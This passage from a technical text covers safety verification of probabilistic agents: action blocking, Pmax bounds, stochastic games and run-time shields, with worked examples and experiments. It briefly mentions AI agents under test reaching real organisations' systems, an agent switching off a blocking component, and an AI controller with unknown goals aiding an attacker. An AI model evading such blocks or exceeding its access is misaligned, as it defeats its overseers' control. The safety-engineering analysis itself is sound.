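Blocking *repair* or *careful* leaves Pmax unchanged and removes the agent's safest strategy. To lower Pmax, the engineer has to block something that every maximising strategy depends on.

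With a safety threshold of 0.1, blocking either *fast* or *continue* is enough, since only the two together exceed it. Junges and colleagues give a similar example with a limit of 0.3. One combination of actions in two states reaches a bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations stay within the limit. Removing either action in the unsafe combination makes the whole model safe. However, if the allowed actions in each state are fixed in advance, allowing all three safe combinations also allows the unsafe one, because each of its two actions occurs in a safe combination.

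Deciding which actions to remove is hard in larger models. Junges and colleagues show that the number of minimal sets of conflicting actions can grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) assign a penalty to removing each action and search for the lowest-penalty set of removals that preserves the guarantee. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case efficiently.

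### Pmax is not a forecast

A Pmax of 0.2 is an upper limit on the probability of harm, not a prediction of harm in one job out of five. If the owner has programmed the agent to choose *careful* and *repair*, it causes harm in one job out of 91, although the MDP and its Pmax are the same.

A Pmax above the threshold therefore means that the constraints alone do not keep the system within it. The system may still be safe in use, but showing this requires evidence about the strategy it actually follows. If Pmax is below the threshold, no such evidence is needed, as long as the model is right.

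The bound also applies to one run of the model, which here is one job. With *continue* blocked, each job has at most a 0.0625 chance of harm. Over ten jobs, the chance of harm in at least one can still reach 1 − 0.9375^10, or about 0.48. An owner who cares about harm over a month of work should set the threshold for the whole month.

### When the bound is valid

Heck and colleagues say that blocking guarantees safety only "within the assumed model". The proof above relies on the model in several places, and a modeling error in any of them can make the true probability of harm higher than the computed maximum.

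The list of actions must be complete. Suppose the agent can also choose *skip* in *working*, which omits the usual checks and leads to *harm* with probability 0.3 and to *done* otherwise. An analyst who overlooks *skip* and blocks *fast* and *continue* will compute a maximum of 1/91, but the true maximum is 0.3. Testers made a similar mistake in 2026, when AI agents under test gained access to real organisations' systems through an internet connection that the testers believed was absent, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). No algorithm for Pmax can detect such an omission, since the list of actions is part of its input. Including an action that the system cannot take is a safer mistake, because it can raise the computed maximum but not lower it.

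The transition probabilities must also be correct. If a repair causes harm with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the maximum with *fast* and *continue* blocked is 1/46, about twice the computed value.

The probabilities must also be correct given everything the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose the outcomes of different actions were independent and the agent could foresee the outcome of each available action. In *working*, the probability that at least one action would lead to a fault is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. In *fault*, the probability that at least one would lead to harm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and otherwise the agent could choose *repair* and try again. Writing w and f for the values of *working* and *fault* as before, this gives w = 0.46f and f = 0.55 + 0.45w, so w is about 0.32. The agent can exceed Pmax because its behaviour is no longer a strategy of the MDP, since a strategy may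 use the past but not the result of a random draw that has yet to happen.

The analyst also has to label the bad states correctly. Suppose one in ten of the jobs that go straight from *working* to *done* under *fast* leaks private data. If the analyst counts these jobs as successes, the computed maximum for the unrestricted agent is still 0.2. Counting leaks as harm gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. The bound of 0.2 is correct for *harm* as defined in the model, but that definition leaves out the leaks.

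Finally, the agent must not be able to get around the block. Suppose a run-time component is supposed to replace *continue* with *repair* but fails one time in ten. Attempting *continue* is then a new action in *fault* that leads to *harm* with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, to *working* with probability 0.81 and to *done* with probability 0.05. With *fast* still available, the maximum rises from 0.0625 to about 0.083. If the agent can switch the component off at any time, the maximum returns to 0.2. An analyst who doubts the block should therefore model the ways around it as further actions.

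### One optimiser or two

A single strategy is the wrong model when the owner controls the choice in *working* and an attacker who can interfere with repairs controls the choice in *fault*, because the owner and the attacker have opposite goals.

A *turn-based stochastic two-player game* keeps the two apart. It is an MDP whose states are divided between two players, here a controller and its environment. In each state, the player to whom it belongs picks the action, and chance then determines the next state as usual. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention the attacker and defender of a secure network as a typical use. A controller strategy σ and an environment strategy π together induce a Markov chain, and the smallest probability of harm that the controller can guarantee is

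V = min over σ of max over π of P^{σ,π}(*harm*).

The optimality equations take a minimum in the controller's states and a maximum in the environment's states:

w = min(0.1f, 0.4f) and f = max(0.1 + 0.9w, 0.5).

The solution is f = 0.5 and w = 0.05. The owner chooses *careful*, the attacker chooses *continue*, and V is 0.05. This equals Pmax with *fast* blocked, because committing to *careful* in effect removes *fast* from the model.

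Letting one optimiser make both choices can lead to a wrong verdict in either direction. With a threshold of 0.1, an analyst who looks at the Pmax of 0.2 will reject the system, although the owner can keep the probability of harm at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.03, an analyst who looks at the Pmin of 1/91 will conclude that the owner can meet the threshold. But the strategy that achieves 1/91 includes choosing *repair* in *fault*, where the owner does not control the choice.

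The second mistake is more dangerous. Any pair of strategies σ and π amounts to a single strategy of the MDP, so V always lies between Pmin and Pmax. Pmax may be too pessimistic about what the controller can achieve, but it is still a valid upper bound. The controller is not guaranteed to achieve Pmin when someone else makes some of the choices.

Merging the two players incorrectly can also lead the owner to choose the wrong action. Suppose the owner has a third option in *working*, called *manual*, which leads to *harm* with probability 0.03 and to *done* otherwise. Minimising over both players' choices selects *careful*, because *careful* followed by *repair* has a value of 1/91. Against the attacker, *careful* leads to harm with probability 0.05, so *manual* is better and V is 0.03. An owner who follows the merged analysis therefore accepts a risk of 0.05 while believing it to be 1/91.

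Using one maximiser for everything is still correct when the analyst trusts neither side. If the controller is an AI system with unknown goals, its choices might help the attacker. A bound that holds whatever the system's goals are must cover this case, and Pmax does. Dräger and colleagues apply the same standard to sets of allowed actions, requiring the specification to hold whichever allowed action the controller takes and whatever the environment does. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the controller may leave both options open.

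Analysts also have to decide which players will cooperate. Chen, Forejt and colleagues give an example with three players and four states in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. Players 1 and 3 together can reach a target from the initial state with probability at least 0.5. Players 1 and 2 together cannot guarantee any positive probability, because player 3 can block the way forever. In a larger case study, they examined an algorithm for managing energy in a microgrid, a small local electricity network. They found that users could have a strong incentive to deviate from the algorithm, which an analysis that assumed everyone would follow it would have missed. They proposed changes to remove the incentive.

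In a turn-based game, V is the same whether the controller or the environment commits to its strategy first. Chen and colleagues derive this from a known theorem on zero-sum games. V does depend on what each player knows when it moves. Suppose a defender can protect one of two servers, and an attacker, who can attack only one, succeeds if that server is unprotected. The attack always succeeds if the attacker moves second and sees the defence, and always fails if the defender moves second and sees the attack. If they move simultaneously, the defender can toss a coin and limit the attacker's probability of success to 0.5. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) calls simultaneous games concurrent, since the players decide without knowing each other's actions. Modelling such a situation as a turn-based game gives one player information that it would not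 have in reality.

Games are harder to solve than MDPs in theory. Reachability in an MDP can be solved in polynomial time, while Dräger and colleagues place the corresponding problem for turn-based games in the intersection of NP and co-NP, a class that may contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. They note that value iteration and strategy iteration also work efficiently for games in practice.

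The second player, the environment, can represent a probability that the analyst does not know exactly, rather than a person or a program. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, a robot can reach its goal with probability 0.5, which is also the probability that one of its moves succeeds. They then let the environment choose that move's success probability anywhere between 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ. The probability that the robot can guarantee falls to 0.5 − Δ, until Δ exceeds 7/18 and a different route becomes better.

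## Blocking actions at run time to keep harm below a threshold

Permanently removing *fast* limits the agent's probability of harm to 0.05, but it restricts even an agent that works fast and repairs every fault. That agent's probability of harm is only 0.0625, so it needs no restriction when the safety threshold is 0.1. A *shield* is a component that checks each proposed action while the system runs. It could let this agent work fast and intervene only if the agent proposed *continue* after a fault. A shield's guarantees depend on whether the threshold is zero or allows some harm.

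### One step of a shielded run

Each step has four stages:

1. The agent proposes an action, or a probability distribution over actions.
2. The shield checks the proposal against the history so far.
3. If the shield allows the proposal, it passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes one that it does allow.
4. Chance determines the next state, and the step becomes part of the history.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes a history and a proposed distribution over actions and returns a distribution over actions. Their histories record each past action and the distribution it was drawn from, because an agent that chose *fast* with probability 0.4 took less risk than one that was certain to choose it. If the agent proposes *fast* with probability 0.4 and *careful* with probability 0.6, and the shield rejects this, the shield drops *fast* and returns *careful* with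 probability 1. Applying a shield to a strategy gives another strategy of the same MDP, so the combination has a definite probability of harm.

The shield can also come before the agent, giving it a list of allowed actions to pick from, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes. Either way, the shield needs the current state, which may not be available when sensor data arrives late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle such delays and tests them in a driving simulator.

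### When no harm is acceptable

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is meant for requirements that a system must never violate. They compute it by solving a *safety game*, in which the environment and the system take turns moving and the system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The shield allows every action after which the system can still win, whatever the environment does. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield must block any action after which the car could no longer brake in time.

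The game gives a worst-case analysis of the environment by ignoring probabilities and treating every possible outcome as one that an opponent could choose. A rough model is therefore enough, as long as it includes everything the real environment can do.

Heck and colleagues restate the two guarantees of classical shields for an arbitrary threshold ν:

- *Strong safety*: whatever strategy the agent follows, the probability of harm with the shield in place is at most ν.
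- *Strong permissiveness*: if a strategy already has a probability of harm of at most ν, the shield never changes its choices.

The classical shield has both when ν = 0. A strategy meets this threshold only if none of its possible runs ends in harm, so the shield can check each run separately.

The automated agent cannot meet a threshold of 0, because its Pmin is 1/91. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such systems by allowing only actions that keep the probability of harm at its minimum, which for this agent are *careful* and *repair*. This shield is very safe, but it would also block *fast* for the agent that repairs every fault.

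### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. They argue that an absolute ban on harm can keep a learning agent from exploring its environment, and that sometimes no strategy satisfies it. Their shield gives each action a value, the probability of harm if the agent takes this action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows action a in state s if

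δ × value(s, a) ≤ the smallest value of any action in s.

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the transition function. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0.

In *working*, *careful* has value 1/91 and *fast* has value 4/91, so the shield allows *fast* if δ is at most 0.25. In *fault*, *repair* has value 10/91 and *continue* has value 0.5, so the shield allows *continue* if δ is at most about 0.22.

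| δ | Allowed in *working* | Allowed in *fault* | Pmax(*harm*) with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | *careful* | *repair* | 1/91 |
| 0.23 | *careful*, *fast* | *repair* | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | *careful*, *fast* | *repair*, *continue* | 0.2 |

With δ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1, each risky action is acceptable by itself. Choosing *fast* and then behaving safely leads to harm with probability 0.044, and choosing *continue* after *careful* leads to harm with probability 0.05. But choosing *fast* and then *continue* leads to harm with probability 0.2. The shield allows *fast* because it calculates the risk as if safe behaviour will follow. When the fault occurs, it applies the same rule again without including the risk already taken.

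The threshold ν does not appear in the rule, so an engineer has to find a suitable δ by trial and error. The shield can also be too strict. For example, a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks *fast* and *continue* even though every strategy of the agent satisfies a threshold of 0.3.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. Shielded agents violated the safety requirement less often than unshielded ones and performed better. Jansen and colleagues observed how Pac-Man's ghosts and the other robots moved in small training environments and turned the frequencies into probabilities, rather than assuming worst-case opponents. The shield's values are therefore correct only if the opponents keep behaving as they did in training.

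### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs for which no rule has both strong guarantees, even if it takes ν and the history into account.

An example with five states is enough for the proof. From *start*, a fair coin toss leads to *left* or *right*. In each of these the agent chooses between *stop*, which leads to *done*, and *go*, which leads to *harm*. Let the threshold ν be 0.5. A strategy that chooses *go* on only one side causes harm with probability 0.5 and is safe, while one that chooses *go* on both sides is certain to cause harm.

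Suppose a shield had both guarantees, and apply it to the strategy that chooses *go* on both sides. There are two cases:

- The shield blocks *go* in *left*. It must then also block it for the strategy that chooses *go* in *left* and *stop* in *right*, because the history and the proposal are the same. That strategy is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
- The shield allows *go* in *left*. To be strongly safe, it must then change the proposal in *right*. But it will make the same change for the strategy that chooses *stop* in *left* and *go* in *right*, which is also safe.

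The correct decision depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. An engineer who knew the agent's whole strategy could compute its probability of harm directly, but a shield receives only the actions the agent proposes during one run.

Other thresholds require a different first step. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and let *start* lead to *left* and *right* with probability x each, straight to *harm* with probability ν − x, and otherwise to *done*. Choosing *go* on only one side then makes the probability of harm exactly ν, and choosing it on both sides makes it ν + x.

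The automated agent has the same problem if it randomises. Suppose it chooses *fast* with probability 0.4 and *careful* with probability 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. It reaches *fault* after *fast* with probability 0.16 and after *careful* with probability 0.06. If it chooses *continue* in both cases, the probability of harm is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, which exceeds the threshold. If it chooses *continue* in only one case and the safest actions otherwise, the probability is at most 0.087. When the agent is in *fault* after *fast*, a shield cannot determine whether *continue* is acceptable, because this depends on what the agent would have done after *careful*.

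### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield that cannot have both strong guarantees can still have one. Heck and colleagues construct two such shields, using different assumptions about the branches that the current run did not take. For the *optimistic* shield, they assume the safest possible behaviour on those branches, and for the *pessimistic* shield, they assume the most harmful.

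Both keep a running total. Let Qmin(s, d) be the probability of harm if the agent makes the choice d in state s and then behaves as safely as possible, and let Qmax(s, d) be the same probability if it then behaves as harmfully as possible. For a history with states s_0, s_1, … and choices d_0, d_1, …, including the choice now proposed, let p_k be the probability of the path up to s_k. The totals are

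incurred risk = Σ_k p_k × (Qmin(s_k, d_k) − Pmin(s_k))

incurred safety = Σ_k p_k × (Pmax(s_k) − Qmax(s_k, d_k)).

Incurred risk is how much the agent's choices have added to the lowest possible probability of harm, and incurred safety is how much they have taken off the highest. Pmin and Pmax are these lowest and highest probabilities in the initial state, and ν is the threshold. The optimistic shield allows a proposed action as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − Pmin. The pessimistic shield allows a proposed action if the incurred safety is at least Pmax − ν, and otherwise allows only the safest actions.

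Heck and colleagues illustrate the two shields with a small MDP. In s_0 the agent can choose *risky*, which leads to harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise to s_1, or *safe*, which always leads to s_1. In s_1 it has the same two options, with s_2 as the next state. The only action in s_2 causes harm with probability 0.1. The probability of harm is therefore 0.1 without any *risky* action, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with two. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent can take at most one *risky* action.

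No δ-shield can enforce this limit. In both s_0 and s_1 the safest action has value 0.1 and *risky* has value 0.19, so a δ-shield allows *risky* in both states or in neither.

Suppose the agent proposes each action with probability 0.5 in s_0. The calculation is as follows.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm after this choice | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
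| Running total | incurred risk 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | incurred safety 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Limit | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | replace with *safe* |

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary here, because the agent might have chosen *safe* in s_1 and ended at 0.145. But after the replacement, the incurred safety is 0.081, so the shield allows *risky* in s_1.

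The optimistic shield makes the opposite mistake if the agent then always proposes *risky* in s_1. In runs where the agent chose *risky* in s_0, the second *risky* action adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. In runs where it chose *safe*, *risky* adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows every proposal. But the risks on the two branches add up, so the actual probability of harm is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.2305. In the five-state MDP, the optimistic shield even allows *go* on both sides, which makes harm certain.

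Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and the pessimistic shield strongly safe. Each also has a weaker form of the other guarantee. For any single run under the optimistic shield, some safe strategy could have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield interferes only if some unsafe strategy could have made the same choices so far.

For the automated agent and a threshold of 0.1, the pessimistic shield replaces *fast* with *careful* in the first step, because *fast* does not reduce the maximum of 0.2. After *careful*, the incurred safety is 0.15, and the shield allows every action from then on, including *continue*. The shield is safe, but it interferes with the fast agent that repairs every fault.

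### Shields that cannot allow any more

In the five-state MDP, the pessimistic shield blocks *go* on both sides, although allowing it on one side would be safe. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot allow any additional strategy without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield allows *go* in *left* and blocks it in *right*, and another does the reverse. A third allows *go* with a probability of up to 0.5 on each side. None of them is more permissive than the others, so an engineer has to decide which behaviour to allow.

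Saturated shields always exist, but the general proof does not show how to compute one. Heck and colleagues instead build shields step by step from a log of the agent's past proposals. They start with the shield that allows only the safest actions. For each log entry, a program adds the proposal to what the shield allows after the history in that entry, then computes the largest probability of harm under the enlarged shield. The program keeps the addition if this probability is at most ν and discards it otherwise.

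With a threshold of 0.1, a log of the automated agent might lead to these decisions:

| Log entry | Largest probability of harm if added | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *fast* in the first step | 0.044 | keep |
| *continue* after *fast* and a fault | 0.2 | discard |
| *continue* after *careful* and a fault | 0.05 | keep |

The finished shield allows both *fast* followed by *repair* and *careful* followed by *continue*, and blocks only the combination that breaks the limit. A fixed list of allowed actions for each state cannot do this.

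The order of the log affects which entries the program can keep. In the five-state MDP, an entry for *go* in *left* uses up the whole threshold if it comes first, and the program must then discard *go* in *right*. If the log starts with risky proposals that the agent rarely makes, they may use up the threshold before the program reaches useful ones.

This *offline* construction needs a log before the system starts. An *online* version begins without data and extends the shield after each episode (one run of the task). It therefore blocks a risky proposal the first time and may allow it in later episodes. Extending the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. In the five-state MDP, the shield would then allow *go* in whichever state the coin led to, *left* or *right*, and harm would be certain.

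Heck and colleagues also construct *memoryless* shields, which decide by the current state alone. For deterministic strategies, a memoryless shield that lists allowed actions is the same as a *permissive strategy*, a rule that assigns each state a set of actions instead of a single one. Dräger and colleagues compute permissive strategies with an NP-hard search. The log-based construction avoids this search by considering only proposals that the agent has made.

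### Safety and permissiveness in experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone delivery tasks of different sizes. On each model they tested a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent they had trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. They tested each pair of model and agent at three thresholds, for a total of 36 combinations. They measured permissiveness as the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

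The following results are for the greedy agent with a threshold of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of harm and the share of allowed actions. The additive variant of the δ-shield limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount instead of a factor.

| Model | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 93.6% | 0.125; 96.8% |
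| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87.0% | 0.097; 90.8% |
| Drone, small | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Drone, large | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% |

The classical shield is most clearly too restrictive in the corridor, where it blocks 98 per cent of the greedy agent's actions even though the agent meets the threshold without a shield. On the small drone model, the offline shield allows about three times as many actions as the classical one, and harm reaches the threshold of 0.2. The additive δ-shield allows every action on that model, and harm exceeds the threshold.

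The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. On the large drone model, it allowed more actions than the offline shield and still stayed below 0.2, but its rule does not guarantee this, so an engineer would have to check each case. The original δ-shield, which compares risks by a factor, behaved exactly like the classical shield throughout, because every model has a strategy that avoids harm completely and no positive risk is within a fixed factor of zero.

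The pessimistic shield did no better. Its share of allowed actions was within half a percentage point of the classical shield's in all 36 combinations. This is probably because the formula multiplies each contribution to incurred safety by the probability of the path so far, and after a few random steps any particular path is very unlikely. An agent can then behave well for a long time without accumulating enough incurred safety to be allowed a single risky action. The optimistic shield was too permissive. For the greedy agent on the small drone model, it let the probability of harm reach 0.161, although the threshold was 0.01.

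Heck and colleagues built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent it would then shield. Despite this advantage, the offline shields helped little when the agent seldom repeated itself. For the random agent on the small drone model, the offline shield allowed 72.2 per cent of actions at a threshold of 0.2, the same as the classical shield. A memoryless shield allowed 81.2 per cent, because it applies what it has learned about a state regardless of the history that led there. For the greedy agent on the same model, ignoring the history was a disadvantage, and the memoryless shield allowed only 23.9 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for the offline shield.

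The shields were fast enough to use on these models, the largest of which has about 87,000 states. The online shield, usually the slowest, handled at least 700 proposals per second, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory.

### Shields that learn their model

All these shields require known transition probabilities, which an agent learning in a new environment usually lacks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only the graph of possible transitions is known. While the agent learns its task, the program counts how often each transition occurs. In the standard setting, it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield after every 1,000 episodes.

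Early estimates are based on little data, so the program can build an interval MDP, which gives a range for each probability. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the robust shield can allow more actions.

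The guarantee depends on how the program computes the ranges. Brorholt and colleagues compare three methods, and only one provides a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data. Its ranges contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which was 90 per cent in the experiments. This method also needs the most data, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The program therefore uses a faster method by default, which approaches the true probabilities in the long run but gives no guarantee at any particular time.

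Even with correct probabilities, the shield would not guarantee a limit on harm over the whole run. It allows an action if the agent could then keep the probability of harm over the next h steps at or below 5 per cent. Like the δ-shield, it assumes safe behaviour in the future and ignores risks already taken, so the 5 per cent limit starts again in every state. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose risk is closest to that of the safest action. This would happen to the automated agent in *fault*, where even *repair* leads to harm with a probability of about 0.11.

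The number of steps h can greatly affect safety. Brorholt and colleagues designed an environment to show delayed risk, in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With h at 75 or less, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With h at 100, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

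During training, the agent also ignores the shield in 5 per cent of steps and picks at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. Without these exceptions, a robust shield may block a harmless action only because it is untried, and the agent will never collect the data needed to show that it is harmless. When Brorholt and colleagues limited exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But the exceptions do not always solve the problem. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, the shield kept the agent on a route it already knew, even though a safer one might have existed, and 8.3 per cent of the final strategy's episodes were unsafe.

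## Average-case analysis by fixing or sampling a strategy

Pmax covers every strategy an agent might follow, but an owner who wants to insure a fleet of agents needs to know how often they will actually cause harm, which depends on how they choose their actions. An analyst can observe a strategy, assume one, or average over many, and these methods can give different averages for the same MDP.

### Three different averages

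The most direct average comes from an observed strategy. Suppose the logs show that the automated agent chose *fast* on 30 per cent of its visits to *working* and *continue* after 20 per cent of its faults. If it makes each choice independently with these probabilities, the values of *working* and *fault* are

w = (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) × f = 0.19f
f = 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9w) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.72w,

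so the probability of harm is w ≈ 0.040.

When analysts have no logs, they often use the uniform random strategy. The equations become w = 0.25f and f = 0.3 + 0.45w, so the probability of harm, w, is about 0.0845.

Another option is to compute the probability of harm for each strategy in some set and take the mean. The four memoryless deterministic strategies have probabilities of 1/91, 0.05, 0.0625 and 0.2, so their mean is about 0.0809.

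One might expect 0.0845 and 0.0809 to be equal, since each action has probability 0.5 in both calculations. Up to the first return to *working*, the calculations do agree. Both give a probability of 0.075 that harm occurs before any return, and a probability of 0.1125 that a repair sends the agent back to *working*. After a return, the uniform random strategy draws new actions, so its chance of harm is again 0.0845. A memoryless deterministic strategy repeats its earlier choices. Only the two strategies that choose *repair* ever return, and they will never choose *continue*, so their average chance of harm after a return is only about 0.052. The totals are

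- uniform random strategy: 0.075 + 0.1125 × 0.0845 ≈ 0.0845
- mean over the four strategies: 0.075 + 0.1125 × 0.052 ≈ 0.0809

The difference disappears in a model where no run visits a state twice. It also disappears if the analyst averages over deterministic strategies that may use the history, because a second visit to *working* has a new history and therefore an independent choice. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) suggests using this equality to check that a program samples strategies uniformly.

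The uniform random strategy and the mean over strategies also depend on how the modeller divides up the actions. If *fast* appears twice in the model under different names, the uniform random strategy chooses it two times out of three, and the probability of harm rises to about 0.104. The mean, now over six strategies, rises to about 0.098, while Pmax and Pmin stay the same.

The mean over the four strategies is correct for a fleet in which each agent has fixed habits and every combination of habits is equally common, while the uniform random strategy is correct for an agent that chooses at random. If neither description fits, both averages reflect the modelling assumptions more than the system's behaviour.

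### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Once a strategy is fixed, the analyst can estimate the probability of harm by simulation instead of by solving equations. *Statistical model checking* simulates many independent runs, checks each one against the requirement and counts the violations. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (Ngo and Legay, 2016) describes using it to estimate a probability or to test whether a probability is above a threshold.

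For an estimate, the analyst chooses an acceptable error ε and an acceptable probability δ of missing the true value by more than ε. A sufficient number of runs is

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

With ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to 26,492 runs, regardless of the model's size. The simulator generates states only as it reaches them. Ngo and Legay used this method on an embedded control system with about 2^155 states, far too many for a model checker to list, and checked 90 properties in almost two hours.

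The error ε is absolute, so measuring rare harm accurately takes many runs. If the agent always chooses *careful* and *repair*, its true probability of harm is 0.011, and an estimate with ε = 0.01 cannot distinguish this from 0.001 or 0.02. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 2.65 million.

Testing whether a probability exceeds a threshold can take far fewer runs than estimating it. To test whether the agent's probability of harm is above 0.1, the analyst can compare two hypotheses, "at least 0.11" and "at most 0.09", using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The program starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.11/0.09 after each harmful run and by 0.89/0.91 after each harmless run. It stops when the ratio reaches 99, which favours the higher value, or 1/99, which favours the lower. These limits keep the probability of each kind of error at about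 1 per cent. An agent that always chooses *fast* and *continue* causes harm with probability 0.2, so the test would typically end after about 200 runs.

The test slows down when the true value is close to the threshold. D'Argenio and colleagues applied a version of it to a model of a wired network protocol in which the true probability was 0.86. The test took 3.5 seconds for a threshold of 0.8 and 737 seconds for 0.85.

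### The strategy hidden in a simulator

A simulator has to resolve each choice it reaches before it can take the next step. If the analyst has not specified a strategy, the simulator's programmers have in effect chosen one, perhaps unintentionally.

Ngo and Legay give an example in SystemC, a C++ library for simulating hardware and software together. Two threads share a variable x, which starts at 1. One thread adds 1 to x if x is zero or less, and the other subtracts 1 if x is positive. If the adding thread runs first, it does nothing, and x ends at 0. If the subtracting thread runs first, x drops to 0 and then returns to 1.

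The standard simulator always runs threads in the order they joined its queue, which here puts the adding thread first. The estimated probability that x ends at 1 is therefore 0, a result that depends on the order of two lines in the program. Simulating more runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not change the estimate.

Ngo and Legay replaced the fixed order with a random one, in which each waiting process is equally likely to go next. They write that the probability should ideally be 0.5, because designers often do not know the final schedule and the result of verification should not depend on it. These are good reasons to distrust the 0 from the fixed order, but they apply equally to 0.5. The probability ranges from 0 to 1 over all possible schedules. It will be exactly 0 or 1 for a product that always uses the same order, and 0.5 is correct only for a scheduler that chooses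 at random with equal probability.

A random order can still find errors that a fixed order would never trigger, although it may take many runs. In a model with 216 possible orders, Ngo and Legay's scheduler produced about 136 different orders in 216 runs, and needed 1,382 runs on average to produce them all. They attribute this to a poor random number generator, but a perfect one would do little better. If all 216 orders are equally likely, 216 runs produce about 137 different orders on average, and producing them all takes about 1,286 runs.

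### Strategies as seeds

When a model is too large for value iteration, an analyst can sample many strategies, estimate the probability of harm under each, and report the highest and lowest estimates. Storing the strategies is difficult because a strategy that depends on the history needs an entry for every possible history.

Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, represent each strategy by a single integer instead. At every step, the simulator does the following:

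1. It appends the sequence of states so far to the strategy's integer.
2. It computes a hash of the result, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. It uses the hash as the seed of a pseudo-random number generator, whose output selects the action.

A separate generator with a fresh seed in each run determines the chance outcomes. Strategy number 17 therefore always chooses the same action after the same history, while its choices after different histories are unrelated. To sample memoryless strategies, the simulator hashes only the strategy's number and the current state.

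Fixing the seed of one generator for a whole run would not work. The generator's third output would be the same in every run, so the agent's third choice could not depend on whether a fault had occurred.

Testing many strategies also makes it more likely that at least one estimate is badly wrong. If each of 300 estimates has a 1 per cent chance of missing by more than 0.01, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. An analyst who reports the highest estimate is likely to pick one that is too high by luck. Legay and colleagues warn that with enough strategies and a fixed number of runs for each, the highest estimate tends to 1 and the lowest to 0, whatever the true values.

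The remedy is to demand more confidence in each estimate. For M strategies, D'Argenio and colleagues use

N = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²), rounded up.

With M = 300 and ε = δ = 0.01, each strategy needs 54,986 runs, about twice as many as if only one strategy were evaluated. The total is about 16.5 million runs, most of them for strategies that are clearly not extreme.

### Smart sampling

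D'Argenio and colleagues avoid much of this waste with a method they call *smart sampling*, which quickly drops unpromising strategies. Suppose an analyst uses it to look for the automated agent's most harmful strategy, with a budget of 100,000 runs per round:

1. The program tests 317 random strategies with 317 runs each. The highest share of harmful runs is a rough estimate of the maximum, say 0.2.
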